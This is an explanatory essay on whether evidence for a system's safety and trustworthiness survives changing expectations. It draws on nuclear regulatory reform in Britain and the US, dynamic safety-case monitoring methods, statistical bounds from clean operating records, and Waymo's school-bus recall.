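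These limits are separate from the ALARP duty. An operator may do everything reasonably practicable and still leave an unacceptable risk. A broadly acceptable risk may also be higher than the law allows because the operator has ignored a cheap improvement, although ONR won't usually pursue such cases.

HSE inferred what people would tolerate largely from the risks they already ran. The limit for workers reflected dangerous jobs such as deep-sea fishing, and HSE compared the limit for the public mainly with the average risk of dying on the roads. About 5,000 people died on Great Britain's roads in 1988, or roughly 1 in 11,000. By 2023 the figure was about 1,600, or 1 in 41,000. If road deaths show what people will tolerate, the limit for the public should now be about four times stricter. The duty to reduce risks further matters more in practice, but the limit was meant to express society's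 expectations and has not changed.

Comparing numbers also misses some of what people object to. Many people find one accident that kills 100 people more frightening than 100 accidents that kill one person each. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazards such as chemical works, accepts that such societal concerns often matter far more than individual risk when deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. But HSE generally considers these concerns itself and does not expect each operator to do so. An operator's ALARP argument may therefore leave out the objection that matters most to people living near the plant.

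### Britain relaxes its demands

In 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) concluded that excessive caution had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable.

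The democratic case for this is that voters can remove a government but not HSE. But the government is also nuclear power's chief promoter, and Fingleton took its commitment to new reactors as given. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in the November 2025 Budget. In its detailed response the following March, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it asked a panel of independent experts to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply HSE's regions, not to revise them.

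The taskforce also wanted to abolish the gross disproportion test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the taskforce's proposal to ask only whether a measure is proportionate. It also notes that a 2011 judgment in the country's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation while maintaining the protection of workers and the public, and planned to settle any changes by the end of 2026.

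The definition can determine whether an operator must make an upgrade. If Parliament fixed the multiplier at two, the operator with 30 years left to run would have to spend at most £2.4 million and could refuse the £3 million pump, even though neither the pump nor the accident had changed.

ONR's lower objective for people living off-site has been a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year from normal operation. The government called this overly conservative, because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. In July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed raising the figure to 0.1 mSv and renaming it a "regulatory focus level". Under the proposal, inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements" once a plant meets the level. ONR said the new figure took account of measurement accuracy and of the doses around existing and modern plants.

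The standard assumption in radiation protection is that risk rises in proportion to dose, by roughly 5 per cent per sievert. On that assumption, 0.02 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in a million, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, and 0.1 mSv carries about 5 in a million. The government says it is changing neither the assumption nor HSE's framework. It may be sensible to stop pursuing risks this small, but somebody still has to explain why the public should regard 5 in a million as negligible. ONR intended to update its framework again once the expert panel had reported. The panel's findings were due by June, but ONR was still waiting for them in late July.

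If ONR adopts the change, a plant that exposes its neighbours to 0.05 mSv will meet the lower figure, which it now misses, without any change to the plant. Its operator will still have a legal duty to reduce the dose where reasonably practicable, but ONR will not normally press it to do so. The neighbours' expectations may stay the same, so changing a regulator's criteria can create a gap between those criteria and what the public expects.

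Most of the British programme was unfinished in autumn 2026. In June, ONR had issued new guidance to restore safety cases to their original purpose as practical tools for operators (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). Regulators and industry planned to have the new methods fully in use by mid-2027 (ONR, *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, 2026). The changes affect how operators write their cases and leave the required level of plant safety the same.

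The consultation on ONR's principles closed on 18 September, and ONR expected the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In August, 39 Essex Chambers judged that nothing ONR had done so far amounted to a "radical reset" of licensing. The plans that regulators sent to ministers were mostly about licensing new technologies and construction projects more quickly (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

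Larger changes need legislation. The government wants ONR to be able to consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. At present, ONR believes it cannot lawfully weigh matters such as "keeping the lights on". If Parliament agrees, people who want cheap electricity would gain some influence over decisions about plants that ONR has already judged acceptable. A new commission would settle disputes between regulators, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* reports that the government expects the commission to be fully working by summer 2028.

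### America does the same

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The order told the commission to reconsider the assumption that risk is proportional to radiation dose, as well as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the American counterpart of ALARP. It also called for strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes to a reactor under construction.

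In July 2026, the NRC proposed abolishing ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a rule that has required operators for 50 years to keep radiation exposure below the legal limits where possible. The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea, but that in practice it had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures, and that people disagree about what is "reasonable". The change was still only a proposal at the end of August.

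An existing plant would not have to change anything if the NRC adopted the proposal. The backfit rule restricts new requirements, so it would not prevent the NRC from removing an old one. An operator could keep its present precautions or drop those that served only to bring doses further below the limit. The proposal goes further than ONR's, because British operators would still have the legal duty even where inspectors stopped enforcing it.

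### AI and the ten-year interval

In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advised developers to build on existing nuclear engineering principles. They also advised them to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. They wanted operators to manage the system throughout its life, since its performance can decline as conditions change. In its own guide to safety cases, the British regulator, ONR, requires operators to disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a case, and to check the results.

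The British method is harder to apply to AI than to pumps because relevant good practice comes from experience with similar equipment, and nuclear operators have little experience with AI. For novel technology, ONR treats whatever good practice exists as a starting point and expects a more detailed argument from the operator. The ten-year review interval is also a problem. It is reasonable for a concrete containment building, but a developer might replace an AI model several times before the next review. ONR's guide lets operators bring a review forward when standards change significantly or spread the work over the decade, and they would probably have to do one or the other for an AI system.

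## Which changes in expectations can earlier evidence survive?

ONR would not let EDF rely on its original fault analysis for Sizewell B without showing how much of it still held under modern standards. Any organisation with old test results has to sort through them in the same way when expectations change. A sceptic might say that the effort is pointless, because no test done today can show that a system will be trustworthy tomorrow:

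1. A system is trustworthy only if it meets its stakeholders' expectations.
2. Nobody knows what stakeholders will expect in future.
3. Verification needs a fixed criterion.
4. Therefore nobody can verify now that a system will be trustworthy in future.

### Testing the sceptic's premises

The premise about meeting expectations comes directly from the ISO/IEC definition. It is sound, although it doesn't specify when people hold those expectations. Counting only the expectations that people are entitled to hold would exclude some whims, but what people are entitled to expect also changes.

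Future expectations can be partly anticipated. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, accepts that nobody can fully predict how values will change, but thinks it useful to anticipate as much as possible. Estimates of how fast values change vary widely. The psychologist Geert Hofstede thought that a culture's values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens, while other researchers have measured faster shifts. Expectations of a particular product can change faster still. The patients' association made its demand on the shuttle ten times stricter after one accident in another city, though its members may have valued safety just as much before.

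We can also know a range without knowing the exact value. Nobody knows how tall next year's patients will be, but a doorway 2.2 metres high will let almost all of them through.

Verification needs a fixed criterion, but that criterion can stay the same while expectations change. For example, an auditor can check the claim "The hospital acts on every new demand within 60 days" against dated letters, even though nobody knew in advance what the letters would ask for.

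The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds only for a claim that covers anything people might ever expect. No evidence could support such a claim, because people might expect something that no machine can do.

This problem is separate from the ordinary difficulty of predicting how a system will behave. Engineers have reasonable methods for that. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses a model by Strigini and Povyakalo for the probability that software will survive n independent demands without failing:

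$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1-p_{nf})(1-p_{F|f})^n$$

Here $p_{nf}$ is the probability that the software has no faults, and $p_{F|f}$ is the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand. Software without faults never fails, so the first term stays the same as n grows. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the software has no faults can therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that it will survive its whole working life. In this model, a fault is a departure from the software's requirements. If patients' expectations change and the requirements change with them, the 90 per cent still refers to the old requirements, and an engineer has to estimate the probability again for the new ones.

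### Dated, bounded and process claims

Adding a date to the ISO/IEC definition makes it easier to see which claims the sceptic's argument affects. Let S(t) be the stakeholders at time t, and E(t) the set of expectations that they hold at that time. The claim that a system is trustworthy at time t is then

$$T(t):\ \text{at time } t \text{ the system satisfies every expectation in } E(t)$$

An open-ended claim asserts T(t) for every future time, and the sceptic is right that nobody can verify it. The following claims are more modest:

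- A dated claim states that the system satisfied every expectation on a written list L at a stated time.
- A bounded claim states that the system, under stated conditions, satisfies every expectation in a stated range R, whether or not anybody holds it yet.
- A process claim states that whenever E(t) comes to include an expectation that the system does not satisfy, the organisation will notice and, within a stated time d, either make the system satisfy it or withdraw the system.

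A dated claim stays true when expectations change. If the assistant met the hospital's list on 1 March, that will still be true in ten years, but the claim doesn't cover 2 March. Meeting the list shows that the assistant was trustworthy on 1 March only if the list included everything in E(t) on that day, which validation has to establish.

A bounded claim lasts longer because the system remains trustworthy as long as patients' expectations, E(t), stay inside the range R and the system and its conditions stay the same. Somebody still has to check whether those expectations have moved outside R, but that means talking to patients rather than repeating the tests.

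Choosing a useful range requires some idea of how people will use the system. Bloomfield and colleagues found that developers of driverless vehicles often run trials before anyone has said what the vehicles will be for, which makes it impossible to assess how much people will need to trust them. A vehicle that becomes an essential part of a city's transport must meet stricter demands than one that gives rides at a trade fair.

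"Value robustness" is a similar idea in design research. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) recommends designs that would still be good enough if people ranked or interpreted their values differently. It suggests listing several possible sets of values and choosing the design that scores best on average across them. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it does not establish a bounded claim, because a design with a high average can still fail completely on one of the sets.

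A process claim is about an organisation. It does not guarantee that the system is always trustworthy, since for up to d days patients may be using a system that falls short of their expectations. Evidence for it includes records of past responses and proof that somebody has the authority and money to act. EDF's failure to resolve some shortfalls at Sizewell B within ten years is evidence against a process claim with a much shorter limit.

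Withdrawing a system can also break an expectation. If the assistant is the only way to book an appointment, switching it off fails every patient who needs one. Patients may also come to think that 60 days is too long to wait for a response, in which case the hospital's 60-day claim would still be true but no longer enough for them.

### Why deployment changes expectations

Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, distinguish two types of program. The only criterion for accepting an S-type program is that it satisfies a formal specification in the mathematical sense. A program that finds the prime factors of a number could be one. An E-type program, such as the appointment assistant, deals with a real-world problem or activity, and its acceptability depends on the results it gives users and other stakeholders.

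According to Lehman and Ramil, every E-type program contains an infinite number of assumptions, because the world has unlimited features and a program can represent only some of them. The assumptions may all be harmless when the program comes into use. But some stop being true as users gain experience, their needs and expectations change, and more people use the program in more ways.

Lehman also thought that programs cause some of these changes themselves. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) quotes him as saying, "The moment you install that program, the environment changes." His 1980 paper on the subject, summarised in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), describes an E-type program as having become "a part of the world it models".

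The appointment assistant could change patients' expectations in several ways. Before the hospital introduced it, patients waited 20 minutes for a clerk and were relieved to get through. After a year of instant answers, they see a two-minute wait as a fault. The hospital has moved most of its clerks to other work, so patients who once found the assistant convenient now depend on it. Because it always answers, some people with chest pain call it instead of the emergency number. Interviewers could not have recorded these expectations before the launch because patients did not have them yet.

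Such changes can be hard to notice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) reviews research on how technology and moral values influence each other. Sometimes a new technology causes open controversy, but sometimes people settle into new routines with little public debate. A hospital that only counts complaints could miss the second kind of change until something went wrong.

The evidence for Lehman's general theory is mixed. According to the first of his eight "laws of software evolution", an E-type system becomes "progressively less satisfactory in use" unless people keep adapting it. He based the early laws on a single IBM operating system. Data from later industrial projects were broadly consistent with six of the eight, but Godfrey and German report that other studies cast doubt on several, especially those about how regularly software grows. The measurements also mostly track what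 programmers changed, which is only indirect evidence of what users expected. Still, even without a general law, it is plausible that people adjust their demands to what they have become used to.

If it is right, interviews before launch may be enough for a dated claim, but they are a poor basis for choosing the range of a bounded claim. A small trial is better because it gives some patients time to get used to the system before the hospital asks what they want from it.

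### What 100,000 clean conversations can show

Suppose the assistant has handled 100,000 conversations without missing an emergency. A miss occurs when a caller reports a symptom on the hospital's urgent list and does not reach a nurse. The hospital has set a limit of one miss per 10,000 conversations. These figures are invented.

If every conversation has the same probability p of a miss, and the conversations are independent, the probability of n conversations without a miss is

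$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-np}=0.05$ gives $np=\ln 20$, which is about 3, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{100{,}000} = 0.00003$$

The assistant therefore meets the limit of 0.0001 comfortably. Statisticians call this method the rule of three, and drug-safety specialists use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

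The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The conversations are independent.** Suppose the 100,000 conversations came from 20,000 patients who each called five times and described their problem in the same way. If the assistant always handled all five calls alike, the hospital would really have only 20,000 observations. The bound would be 0.00015, which is above the limit.
- **The hospital would have noticed a miss.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the hospital's checks catch only half of all misses, the bound doubles to 0.00006. If they catch fewer than about 30 per cent, the record no longer supports the limit.
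- **Future conversations will resemble past ones.** The software must stay the same, and so must the mix of callers. If more people with chest pain start calling the assistant, the number of misses per conversation may rise even though the software works exactly as before.

The hospital also chose to count misses per conversation. If 1 conversation in 200 involves an emergency, the record contains 500 emergencies, and the upper bound on the chance of missing any one of them is 3/500, or 0.006. This bound matters more to a patient having a heart attack than the per-conversation bound of 0.00003.

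### Five ways the expectations could change

Patients might later want a stricter threshold, or give "missed emergency" a new meaning. They might expect a new attribute, such as confidentiality. A new group of stakeholders might need consideration, or a new conflict might arise between groups. For three of these changes, the hospital can recalculate the bound from its existing records:

| Change | Relevant record | 95% upper bound | Limit | Does the record support the limit? |
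|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 misses in 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| Stricter threshold | 0 misses in 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | No |
| New meaning of failure | 4 misses in 100,000 | 0.000092 | 0.0001 | Yes, narrowly |
| New group, speakers of one language | 0 misses in 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 | No |

Van der Weij and colleagues classify changes in values differently, distinguishing new values, values that become relevant to a technology, and changes in a value's priority, meaning or specification. These categories help a designer understand why a requirement has changed. But to decide how useful an old test result still is, the hospital mainly needs to know which part of its calculation has changed.

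**A stricter threshold.** The hospital's record already supports a bound of 0.00003, so tightening the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.00005, or to anything else down to 0.00003, would need no new evidence. Meeting a threshold of 0.00001 takes 3/0.00001, or 300,000, clean conversations. The first 100,000 still count if the hospital has recorded which version of the software handled each one and the version has not changed, in which case it needs another 200,000.

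Even a good assistant could easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.000005, half the new limit, it will miss one emergency on average in 200,000 conversations and has only a 37 per cent chance of missing none. After a single miss, the hospital would need about 474,000 conversations in total, with no further misses, to support the claim that the assistant meets the limit.

**A new meaning of failure.** The urgent list leaves out callers who describe an emergency vaguely, like the stroke patient who says only that he feels a bit strange. Suppose patients now expect the assistant to get such callers to a nurse, and reviewers who go back through the records find four whom it did not. The upper bound is now the rate at which four or fewer misses would have only a 5 per cent chance. Writing μ for the expected number of misses, np, and using the Poisson approximation for rare events, the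 hospital has to solve

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^3}{6}+\frac{\mu^4}{24}\right)=0.05$$

The solution is μ ≈ 9.15, so the bound is 9.15/100,000, or about 0.000092, which is just inside the limit. A fifth miss would have raised the bound to about 0.000105.

The reviewers could do this only if the hospital had kept recordings or transcripts and could find out what happened to the callers afterwards. A log containing only the entry "no missed emergency" 100,000 times would be useless under the new meaning. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would also be too small. Even if the reviewers found no misses in it, the bound would be 0.0003, three times the limit.

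When expectations change in several ways at once, evidence that used to support a claim can count against it. Suppose patients want both the wider meaning and the stricter limit of 0.00001. An assistant that only just met that limit would miss an average of one emergency in 100,000 conversations, and four or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The four misses are therefore strong evidence that the assistant does not meet the new expectation.

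**A new group.** The hospital might realise that it has never looked separately at callers who speak a particular language. If only 2,000 of the conversations were in that language, the bound for those callers is 3/2,000, or 0.0015, even though the assistant missed none of their emergencies. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as age groups.

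The low overall rate does not rule out a problem in this group. If the assistant missed an emergency in 0.15 per cent of these conversations and in none of the others, its overall rate would be 0.00003. To support the limit of 0.0001 for this group alone, the hospital needs 30,000 conversations in the language with no missed emergency. These make up 2 per cent of all calls, so the hospital would have to wait until the assistant had handled 1.5 million calls.

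The hospital could reach a conclusion sooner by showing that the assistant performs equally well in every language, but these callers have reason to doubt that it does. The hospital would also need to have logged the language of each call, including calls from people who hung up because the assistant did not understand them.

**A new attribute.** If patients begin to expect confidentiality, the number of missed emergencies tells them nothing about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, explain why by asking how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. They recommend thinking about evidence in terms of measures such as Kemeny and Oppenheim's. If a is the probability of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and b is the probability of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is

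$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong supporting evidence, close to 0 for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for evidence against the claim. The assistant would be equally likely to complete 100,000 conversations without missing an emergency whether or not it leaked patients' details, so the value is 0.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the measure to a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test result is correct. In their example, developers thoroughly checked the oracle against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. With no further information about the oracle or the requirements, they give the old evidence a value of zero. Even when most of the requirements are the same, nobody can tell which parts of the evidence are still good without knowing which checks depend on which requirements.

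Reviewers might be able to use the original recordings to check new expectations that the count of misses doesn't cover. For example, if patients come to expect the assistant to say at the start of each call that it is a machine, reviewers can check the first few seconds of all 100,000 recordings.

**A new conflict.** Keeping recordings helps the hospital respond when the meaning of failure changes, but some patients may want theirs deleted within a month. Others, after a missed stroke, may want the hospital to keep every recording for years. If E(t) contains both expectations about the same recordings, no system can satisfy all of E(t), so T(t) is false for any assistant the hospital might use. The hospital could estimate how many misses would go undetected if it deleted recordings after a month, and this might persuade some people to change their minds. The estimate would not determine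 which group should prevail if they still disagreed.

### Is a new expectation new information?

People who write an assurance case need a way to decide when they have dealt with enough objections. Rushby takes a test from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In an example that Bertrand Russell published in 1912, someone correctly concludes that it is two o'clock by looking at a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Their belief is true and justified, yet they don't seem to know the time.

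One response is to require that the belief be indefeasible, meaning that no further fact would make it unjustified if the person learned of it. Learning that the clock has stopped would make this belief unjustified. Rushby applies this test to assurance cases. A case passes if no new information would make us withdraw our belief in it or, more realistically, if we cannot imagine any that would. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain as long as the people making the case know about them, have examined them and have consciously decided what to do about them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses this approach in an example about people misusing AI for cyberattacks. One remaining doubt is whether monitoring would detect new kinds of attack in time, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

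Suppose the hospital's case passed the test in March, and patients start demanding a limit of 0.00001 in November. It is debatable whether their demand is new information in the relevant sense.

On one view, the new demand defeats the concretion that replaced "can rely on" with a number. The hospital claimed that patients could rely on the assistant, and now it has to withdraw or revise that claim. Its case was never indefeasible, because it could have imagined in March that patients might one day want a stricter limit.

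Rushby discusses a similar worry about dangers that nobody has thought of. His solution is to include evidence that the search for hazards was thorough, so that reviewers can assess the remaining doubt. The hospital could likewise document how carefully it asked patients what they expected, which would help show that its list was complete in March. But a list of expectations can go out of date even when nothing physical has changed, unlike a list of a machine's hazards, which can stay complete as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

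The opposite answer is that the demand is a new event that reveals nothing about the assistant in March. If the clock in Russell's example had been working, the belief that it is two o'clock would be false an hour later, but this would not show that the person had been wrong at two. Likewise, the hospital's claim about March is as well supported in November as it was before.

Whether a claim survives a new demand depends on what it asserts. A dated claim survives, and a bounded claim survives if the demand falls within its range. An undated claim that patients can rely on the assistant does not survive, so a hospital that tells patients "you can rely on our assistant" in November can't defend that statement by pointing out that it was true in March.

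The hospital also has to find out when the expectation arose. If patients already wanted the stricter limit in March but the interviewers never asked about it, their November complaint shows that the hospital's list was incomplete from the start. Old complaints and interview notes may help the hospital tell whether the expectation is new or was missed earlier.

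## Can monitoring keep the argument valid after deployment?

The hospital could say more confidently when its patients' new demand arose if it had been watching for new demands since March. Engineers have methods for reviewing an assurance case while a system runs, but most of these methods monitor the system and treat stakeholders' expectations as fixed.

Denney, Pai and Habli set out the general idea in 2015, calling it dynamic safety cases. A safety case written before deployment relies on guesses about how the system will operate, which operating data can test. Engineers identify where the case is least certain. They then monitor those points, use the data to update their confidence in the claims that depend on them, and respond if confidence falls too far.

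For the shuttle, one weak point is the assumption that the test dummy resembles real pedestrians. The hospital could record how far away the sensors detect each pedestrian and compare this with the distances for the dummy. If people carrying umbrellas were harder to detect, the hospital would trust the assumption less and might halve the speed limit on wet days. It should agree on that response in advance, because managers will be tempted to dismiss the data when there is a queue in the car park.

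### Linking an indicator to a claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, connects data to claims through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, it counts against that claim. A taxi company's average waiting time is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of accidents. Leading indicators, such as how often the software identifies objects with low confidence, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

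Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use the example of a car function that recognises motorway construction sites, partly by detecting traffic cones. Its safety case includes a claim about how well the detector performs, supported by a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 per cent. For each video frame, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the detector missed, and a share of one half or more is a violation. The monitor reports on ten frames at a time.

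In most assurance cases, a violation can only refute the claim or leave it unchanged, and a year without violations has no formal effect at all. Herd and Heinemann want confidence to move by degrees, so they use subjective logic, which describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief is the weight against it, and uncertainty is the weight that nobody can yet assign because there is too little evidence. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, they are

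$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

One success and one failure give a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. A thousand of each give almost exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001. A single probability would be 50 per cent in both cases and would hide the difference in uncertainty. For the cone detector, the test results give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

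The update has two steps. The first pools the new evidence with the old, here by adding the counts. Ten frames without a violation raise r from 2,334 to 2,344 and belief from 0.9558 to 0.9560. The second step applies only if there were violations. It moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to how strongly the new frames count against the claim.

Suppose four of the ten frames are violations. Pooling alone would lower belief only to 0.9543. But the ten frames by themselves have a disbelief of 4/12, or one third. A simple proportional penalty would move a third of the belief, lowering it to 0.64. It would then take about 17,000 clean frames to get back to 0.9543. Herd and Heinemann begin their simulations with a less certain opinion, to allow for doubts about the test data, so theirs recovers more easily.

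This imbalance is deliberate. Four bad frames among thousands of good observations would barely change a conventional statistical estimate, but a safety manager needs to hear about them at once. The method makes sense as an alarm, but its belief value no longer estimates any particular quantity. A belief of 0.64 does not mean that the detector finds 64 per cent of cones.

The method also depends on the threshold. A detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in the claim would keep rising even though the detector's success rate had dropped from 96 to 60 per cent. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. They also assume that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when the same cones stay in view. They could count missed cones only because they had placed the cones in a simulation themselves,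 and a car on a real road would need another way to detect its misses.

### An assurance case that completes itself

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) describes ENTRUST, a method that automates more of the work. It is for software that changes its own configuration during use, so nobody can finish the assurance case beforehand. In one example, an underwater robot that measures properties of the sea with several sensors must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and stay within an energy budget.

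Before deployment, engineers verify the software that controls the adaptation and write the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), leaving gaps for evidence that will depend on the configuration. If a sensor deteriorates at sea, the controller tests other speeds and sensor combinations on a mathematical model of the robot. It selects a configuration that meets the requirements in the model, and the results fill the gaps in the argument.

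ENTRUST can handle a stricter threshold but not a new attribute, in the terms used for the hospital's phone records. If oceanographers want 25 measurements instead of 20, the controller can run the same calculation with the new figure, provided that some configuration achieves it. If people began to expect the robot not to disturb whales, engineers would have to add its noise to the model and a new branch to the argument. In either case, somebody has to enter the change, because the robot's sensors can't detect what people want from it.

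The cone monitor has the same limitation. If road workers came to expect the car to recognise people too, belief in the claim about cones would not change. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, likewise records the thresholds of selected safety requirements and compares them with operating data. This can show that a system has drifted away from a threshold, but not that people have stopped accepting the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues come closer to monitoring the criteria. According to Herd and Heinemann, their approach adds a second layer of indicators to challenge the first, which makes the choice of indicators a claim that evidence can refute.

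### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so.

Waymo's published safety record was excellent. The data that Waymo (2025) released on 16 September ran to the end of June. *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (eWeek, 2025) reports that a neurosurgeon analysed nearly 100 million miles of driving up to mid-2025 and found 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than for human drivers on the same roads.

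On 22 September, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites one media report as the reason and lists no complaints, crashes or injuries. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

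The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, an assistant chief of the district's police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, its lawyers told the company in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a Waymo vehicle passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road.

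Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After an update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the taxi drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with this fault.

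There were no collisions, so crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, however many miles they covered. The figures available in September also described driving from before the faulty update. Later figures, which include the whole period, are even better. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and reported 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In Austin, it had no such crash in 21 million miles. By the rule of three, its rate there is below about 0.14 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, compared with a human rate of 0.17. The Austin data alone therefore support the claim that Waymo causes fewer serious injuries, but they include no information about school buses.

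*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, rightly warns that aggregate measures can obscure rare failures. Better averaging would not have helped here, however, because the vehicles were failing to meet an expectation that the crash figures did not measure.

Waymo says on the same page that it uses its safety case to judge whether its vehicles are safe enough before it releases software. It does not claim that these figures prove they are. Its field monitoring, which is separate from the crash statistics, also picked up an early incident on 22 September. Still, when the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer began by citing 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

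The school district's standard was compliance with the law, so beating the average human driver would not satisfy it. Waymo chose the comparison with human drivers for its crash figures, and the district had no obligation to accept it for buses. Human drivers may be worse at stopping for school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's safety board also looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall. But a fair comparison would require knowing how often Waymo's vehicles meet a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked the company in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

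### A remedy that did not settle the matter

Waymo finished installing its new software on 17 November 2025, 56 days after the first event it traced to the fault. An organisation that had promised to correct such problems within 60 days could have reported success on that date.

In a letter of 5 November, Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The district counted five more violations after that letter, although some of the vehicles involved may not yet have received the new version. The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road at the beginning and end of the school day, including from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply.

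At 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle passed another school bus in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The vehicle was the first to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The recall had corrected one cause of vehicles passing school buses, but a remote assistant's mistake could still lead to the same result.

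In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update. The update may still have made a difference, since more people were looking for violations by then and the later period was much longer. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has not received a citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The inquiry was still open later in November.

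Waymo has responded differently to some other problems, by narrowing the conditions of use until it could support the original claim again. In 2026 it recalled vehicles that might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy, and it restricted freeway driving when it found that vehicles might enter closed freeway construction zones.

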